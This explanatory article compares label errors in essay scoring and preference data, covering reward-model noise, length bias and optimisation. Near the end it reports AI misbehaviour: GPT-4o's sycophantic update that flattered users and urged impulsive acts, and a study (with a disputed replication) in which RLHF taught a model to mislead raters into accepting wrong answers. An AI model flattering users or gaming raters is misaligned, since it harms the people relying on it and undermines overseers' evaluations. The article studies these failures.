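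The developer can, however, rely on the labels less. If a labeller is right 80% of the time, the developer can train the reward model towards a probability of 0.8 for the chosen response instead of 1. Khetan and colleagues also weight labels by the labeller's accuracy, but without needing an expert. They train a model on everyone's labels, estimate each worker's accuracy from how often the worker agrees with the model, and train again. With preferences, this would penalise people with minority tastes as well as careless ones, and people who share the model's mistakes would look accurate. It is safer to estimate accuracy from an expert's sample, for the same reason that an exam board sends a moderator instead of comparing a teacher with the average teacher.

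The sample may also show a pattern in the labeller's errors. Suppose the labeller chose the longer response in 60 of the 100 checked pairs and was wrong in 18 of them, but chose the shorter one in the other 40 and was wrong in only two. The labeller is then right about 70% of the time when choosing the longer response and 95% when choosing the shorter. The developer could use those two figures as training targets, or pay for second opinions only where the labeller chose the longer response.

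## What label errors do to a model trained on them

Seeds, second labels and moderation still leave some wrong labels in the data. A wrong exam mark affects one candidate, but a model trained on wrong labels applies what it learned to every response it later scores or writes. The harm depends largely on whether the errors follow a pattern the model can learn.

Automated essay scoring has the longest record of training models on human marks. Okano and Uto explain in *アノテータのバイアスに頑健な小論文自動採点手法* that one well-known program, e-rater, measures 12 features of an essay and combines them into a score by regression. It has scored writing in the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants, and the GMAT, a test for business school applicants. Newer programs use neural networks that work from the text itself, but they too learn to predict the marks people would give.

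### The square-root ceiling

Researchers usually test an essay-scoring program by comparing its scores with human marks, and often treat the agreement between two human markers as the highest a program could reach. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) shows that this limit is too low and derives a better one.

Suppose each rater's mark is the essay's true score $T$ plus an error that is unrelated to the true score and to other raters' errors. Test sets often use the average of two raters' marks, $Y = T + \bar e$, where $\bar e$ is the average of their errors. The reliability of this average, $\rho_Y$, is the variance of $T$ divided by the variance of $Y$. A perfect program would output $T$ itself, so its correlation with the labels would be

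$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(T,\,T+\bar e)}{\sigma_T\,\sigma_Y} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T\,\sigma_Y} = \frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_Y} = \sqrt{\rho_Y}$$

where $\sigma_T$ and $\sigma_Y$ are the standard deviations. If the program's scores also have the same average and spread as the labels, weighted kappa will be about the same as the correlation.

Uto estimated this ceiling for two public essay collections, ASAP and ELLIPSE. ASAP contains essays on eight topics, and ELLIPSE contains English learners' essays scored on six traits such as grammar. The table shows average weighted kappas. Every row except the first compares scores with the average of two raters.

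| | ASAP | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
| Two human raters with each other | 0.754 | 0.501 |
| A model as error-prone as one rater | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| A perfect model | 0.926 | 0.816 |
| A standard neural network | 0.752 | 0.538 |
| A stronger published model | 0.817 | 0.685 |

The Spearman–Brown formula gives nearly the same ceiling for ASAP. If one rater's reliability is 0.754, the average of two has a reliability of 0.86, and the ceiling is the square root of that, 0.93. A perfect model would agree with this average more closely than two raters agree with each other, because the model makes no errors of its own and the average contains less error than one person's mark.

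Both of the stronger models agree with the labels better than two people agree with each other, but neither is close to perfect. The comparison is approximate because the models' developers used slightly different test set-ups. For ELLIPSE, the stronger model's scores correlated with the labels at 0.717. Dividing by the ceiling of 0.816 gives an estimated correlation of 0.88 with the true scores, compared with about 0.71 for a single rater. A model can be more accurate than the individual raters whose scores it learned from because their separate errors partly cancel over thousands of essays.

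For preference labels, the square-root rule gives the same result as the earlier formula for accuracy, under the same assumptions. If labellers agree 73% of the time, a perfect reward model would match 84% of their labels. A model that matches 78% agrees with the labellers more often than they agree with one another, but could still improve.

The ceiling is less useful if raters share a bias, because "true score" here means the average mark that all raters would give, which includes any taste they have in common. Suppose essays' real quality has a variance of 1, a shared taste for long essays adds 0.25, and each rater's separate errors add 0.5. If length is unrelated to quality, two raters' marks will correlate at 0.71 and the formula will give a ceiling of 0.91.

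| Model | Correlation with the average of two raters | Correlation with real quality |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts real quality exactly | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Copies the taste for length as well | 0.91 | 0.89 |

A developer who chose between the two models by testing them on more human marks would pick the biased one, because it reaches the ceiling while the perfect model falls well short. Uto acknowledges that shared biases would make the ceiling for an ideal model lower than the formula implies.

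### Rater habits in the training marks

Essay-scoring programs can also learn habits that differ between raters. In *The Influence of Rater Effects in Training Sets on the Psychometric Quality*, Wind, Wolfe and colleagues (2018) used data from a large writing test to study the effects of raters who are harsh or who avoid the highest and lowest marks. They found that a program trained on such marks may reproduce both habits.

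The effect of a rater's harshness should depend on which essays they marked. If a testing company assigns essays to raters at random, an essay's text gives no clue to whether its rater was harsh or lenient. The program will then learn the raters' average severity, and the differences between raters will act as random error. But if a harsh rater marked all the essays on one topic, the program will learn to give essays on that topic lower scores.

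Essay-scoring programs perform worse when they learn from biased marks, according to the *2022 Fiscal Year Final Research Report* on Uto's project. In 2021, Uto and Okano proposed first estimating each rater's habits with a statistical model, such as the many-facet Rasch model, and then training the program on corrected scores. *Neural Networks or Linguistic Features?*, a later essay-scoring study, adopted this method but corrected only for severity, to keep the model simple. Even the full method requires a record of who gave each mark, which public essay collections often lack, and it can't remove a bias that all the raters share.

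Zupanc and Štrumbelj (2018), in *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability*, analyzed five years of marks from a large essay assessment. They estimated that rater effects typically moved a score by 2 points out of 50, and by at least 5 points for a tenth of essays. Most of this came from raters' inconsistency rather than their steady habits. Inconsistency is the easier of the two problems for anyone training a model on the marks.

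### Why random errors weaken the signal

Suppose that a share $P$ of labellers prefer response A, and that a share $\varepsilon$ of all labels are then flipped at random. The share of labels for A becomes

$$P' = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1-P) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\varepsilon)\left(P-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If fewer than half the labels are flipped, the more popular response still gets most of them. A reward model with enough data will therefore rank the responses correctly, but with a smaller gap between their scores. The table shows this for the two replies about the presentation, where 73% of people prefer the sympathetic one. The last column compares how many labels it takes to identify the preferred reply with the same confidence.

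| Labels flipped | Labels for the preferred reply | Gap between scores | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10% | 68% | 0.78 | 1.7 times as many |
| 20% | 64% | 0.57 | 3.3 times |
| 30% | 59% | 0.37 | 7.7 times |
| 40% | 55% | 0.19 | 32 times |
| 45% | 52% | 0.09 | 127 times |

Extra labels can make up for a moderate rate of random errors. When the error rate rises from 20% to 30%, the number of labels needed a little more than doubles. It quadruples when the rate rises from 30% to 40%, and at 50% no number of labels is enough.

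### Experiments with noisy preferences

The best-known experiment found a similar curve. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) treated the scores of a large reward model as the truth to control how many labels were wrong. They then trained a smaller language model on the labels with direct preference optimisation, a method that makes preferred responses more likely without a separate reward model. They measured success by how often the trained model's response scored higher than the original model's.

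When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, raising the error rate by 10 percentage points lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model slightly when 45% of labels were wrong, but made it worse when 50% were.

Real datasets may be close to the steep part of the curve. Gao and colleagues cite an estimate that 19% to 37% of one benchmark's human preferences are wrong, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the figure for Anthropic's public dataset at 39%. However, such estimates can count honest minority opinions as errors.

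Gao and colleagues also tried removing pairs whose responses had similar scores. This helped when the errors were concentrated on such pairs, even though a filter setting that worked well removed more than half the data. It did not help when the errors were completely random, because clear pairs were then mislabeled just as often. The filter relies on the same scores that the paper treats as the truth. A real developer would not have those scores, so the reported benefit is probably a best case.

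Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped up to half the labels in Anthropic's dataset and trained reward models of two sizes. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Swapping 16% halved the smaller model's average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses, while halving the larger model's gap took 33%.

The gap is a poor measure of damage, though Wu concludes from it that half the reward signal had gone. The Bradley–Terry model should give smaller gaps when labels are less reliable. If 16% of labels are flipped, for example, a gap of 3 should shrink to about 1.4. Doubling every score would restore the gap without improving any of the model's choices.

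In a more useful test, each reward model chose the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt, and Wu scored the choices with a reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit of choosing shrank as more labels were swapped, and disappeared at 50%. Yet even the reward model trained on 50% swapped labels gave its choices higher scores when it had more responses to choose from. This would happen even with random scores, since the highest of 64 is usually higher than the highest of four. Rising reward scores are therefore no evidence that the responses are getting better.

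Reward models trained on noisier labels also relied more on length. The correlation between length and reward was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 with half of them swapped. Wu seems to use different types of correlation for the two figures, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random ones instead of reversing them. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were random, and to 75.7% when half were. A random choice between two responses is right half the time, so making half the labels random produces roughly as many errors as reversing a quarter of them. The result for 50% is therefore not directly comparable with Wu's more alarming result for 50%.

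### Are mistakes on close pairs harmless?

In experiments, label errors on pairs of similar responses did more harm than expected from the Bradley–Terry formula, by which choosing the slightly worse response is a small mistake. Gao and colleagues found that errors concentrated on close pairs did about as much harm as the same number of random flips. When Wu swapped 30% of labels, swapping the pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping those with the largest gaps left most of it intact.

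Wu's result is hard to explain. Reversing every label on the close pairs trains a reward model to get fine distinctions consistently wrong, but reversing every label on the clear pairs should train it to make worse mistakes. Until someone repeats the experiment, it is weak evidence that label errors on close pairs are the most harmful kind. Together with Gao and colleagues' result, though, it casts doubt on the idea that these errors do almost no harm. They may matter because a language model's responses to the same prompt are usually similar in quality, so a reward model needs to make fine distinctions to be useful.

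The value of these distinctions may also explain why Gooding and Mansoor got their most accurate reward model by training on a mixture of high-agreement and low-agreement pairs. They compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of summaries. The model trained on high-agreement pairs agreed more closely with the experts on factual consistency (a rank correlation of 0.75, against 0.35 for the mixture), but the model trained on the mixture did better on coherence (0.54 against 0.35) and relevance (0.74 against 0.51).

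People tend to agree when one summary is obviously worse, so a model trained on unanimous pairs may learn mainly obvious differences. When Gooding and Mansoor used the reward models to train a summariser, the mixture again gave the best results, measured by how much the summariser's wording overlapped with reference summaries. A random sample also did well, so a developer may not need to select pairs by agreement. However, the training sets were small and covered only summarisation.

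### Errors that more data won't fix

Some errors don't average out because they recur in the same form. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studied training in which a program rewards a model for matching a recorded answer. Accuracy fell measurably when 20% to 30% of the recorded answers were wrong, and the experiment found no safe level of error. With half of them wrong, several modified training methods still did 3.1 to 7.3 percentage points worse than the standard method with correct answers. This is probably because the model attempts each problem many times, and every attempt is scored against the same wrong answer. Similarly, when a seed has a wrong definitive mark, every examiner who marks it is judged against that wrong mark.

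Preference labels can also be wrong more often than carelessness would explain. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that people's preferences in two robot-hand tasks contradicted the task's true reward 55% and 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for coin flips. Unless the datasets were very small, the labellers were probably judging something other than what the reward measured, such as how natural the movement looked.

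In chatbot data, the known biases include preferring longer answers because they look more helpful and preferring fluent answers that are wrong, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Some labellers also favour emotional validation over a better answer, as *CleanRM* (2026) points out. If labellers in general share such a taste, the reward model has no way to distinguish it from quality. With a taste for length of strength $w$, it learns

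$$r = \text{quality} + w \times \text{length}$$

More labels would make the reward model's estimate of $w$ more precise but wouldn't remove the bias. *CleanRM* proposes correcting the model with a small set of trusted labels, which would act rather like an exam board's definitive marks. This can remove the bias only if the people who provide the trusted labels don't share it.

Some systematic errors do little harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* also tested what it calls systematic shift noise, and accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, close to the figure for clean data. A consistent shift, unlike a preference for length, doesn't change the order of the answers, just as an examiner who is equally harsh on everyone still puts the scripts in the right order.

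Even a large error in the labels can go unnoticed. Wu describes a bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that affected which response counted as better in nearly half the examples. People found it only by inspecting the data by hand, months after its release.

Asking labellers to justify their choices might not catch such errors either. Wu asked 50 people to compare pairs of responses and explain each choice, but sometimes showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice the swap 91% of the time, and many gave reasons for preferring the response they had rejected. This suggests that a labeller may defend a label that software has recorded incorrectly, though it doesn't show that the original choices were wrong.

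### What happens under optimisation

A reward model's mistakes matter more when a developer trains a language model to score highly on it, because the language model learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates. Suppose a developer generates 64 responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Quality varies between responses with a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to length. One reward model makes random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another adds 0.5 to the score for each standard deviation of extra length. The table shows how the chosen response compares with the average one, in standard deviations.

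| Reward model | Gain in quality | Gain in length |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2.3 | 0 |
| Random errors | 2.1 | 0 |
| Taste for length | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The two flawed reward models lose the same amount of quality, but more labels would reduce the random errors and not the bias toward length. That bias also makes the chosen responses noticeably longer, although the developer never asked for length.

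Reinforcement learning can go further because it isn't limited to choosing among existing responses. In the earlier example, labellers valued each extra 100 words at 0.4 logits. If the reward model applies the same rate to much longer responses, 500 words of padding will raise the reward by 2 logits. Writing a response that 88% of people prefer to the original would raise it by the same amount, but padding is much easier. The penalty for moving away from the starting model limits padding but doesn't remove the incentive.

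A language model can also exploit reward model errors that no labeller made. Yan and colleagues built a toy example with eight prompts, eight possible responses and a labeller who was always right. The reward model was still far from perfect, partly because the labels covered only a few of the possible pairs. They also argue that overrating a response does more harm in long training than underrating it, because the language model learns to repeat overrated responses but rarely writes underrated ones.

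Schools face a milder version of this problem when they teach to the mark scheme. Some of the biology examiners in Morin and colleagues' study scanned answers for keywords, and a pupil who knew this could learn to include "vasoconstricts" without understanding it. But a pupil practises on a limited number of past papers, and the exam board sets new questions every year. A language model gets a score for every response it writes during training, so it can learn patterns in the reward model's scoring that nobody had noticed.

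*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends collecting new labels as training changes the model's outputs. If the labellers dislike the padding, their new labels will teach the reward model to penalise it. If they like it, their new labels will make the problem worse.

### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning too agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

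The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users can be poor judges of answers that agree with them because, unlike examiners, they have a stake in the answer. Someone who describes a risky plan and gets praise may give a sincere thumbs-up, and a model trained on many such ratings will learn to praise risky plans.

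OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI gave no results from training without the thumbs ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky. OpenAI still considers the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

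OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness as the training, because both relied partly on users' approval. Similarly, a second examiner who shares the first one's preference for neat handwriting will confirm an inflated mark. The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small trial suggested that users liked it, but none of the evaluations for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more like senior examiners, because they judged the model partly against OpenAI's written statement of how it should behave. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the model. It later said that this was the wrong decision, and promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns of this kind block a release.

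### Learning to convince the rater

Besides sycophancy, which exploits what raters like, a model might also exploit what they can't check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. The answers were either responses to questions about a long story or computer programs. After RLHF, the model was no better at either task, but Wen and colleagues report that the rate at which people accepted its wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs.

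A later attempt to replicate part of the study failed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code for the story questions and found that it cut the stories so short that, in GPT-4o's judgement, 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. The language model could rarely find the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it, so training could reward only how convincing an answer sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

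They then gave both models enough of the story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of falling. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as it had in the original study. The original result therefore seems to depend on details of the set-up as well as on the missing text.

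According to Chandna and colleagues, the original study's first author said that withholding the story was deliberate, because human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole text either. But those judges had other help in checking the answers. The replication was limited to one of the settings and did not repeat the tests with people. Chandna and colleagues also found that the programming experiment's code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but they did not rerun that experiment.

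They accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and think this has already happened in products trained on users' ratings. But they dispute how strong the effect is when labellers can judge the answers properly. The original study is better evidence about labellers who can't, such as someone with ten minutes to assess a long program or a medical answer outside their field.
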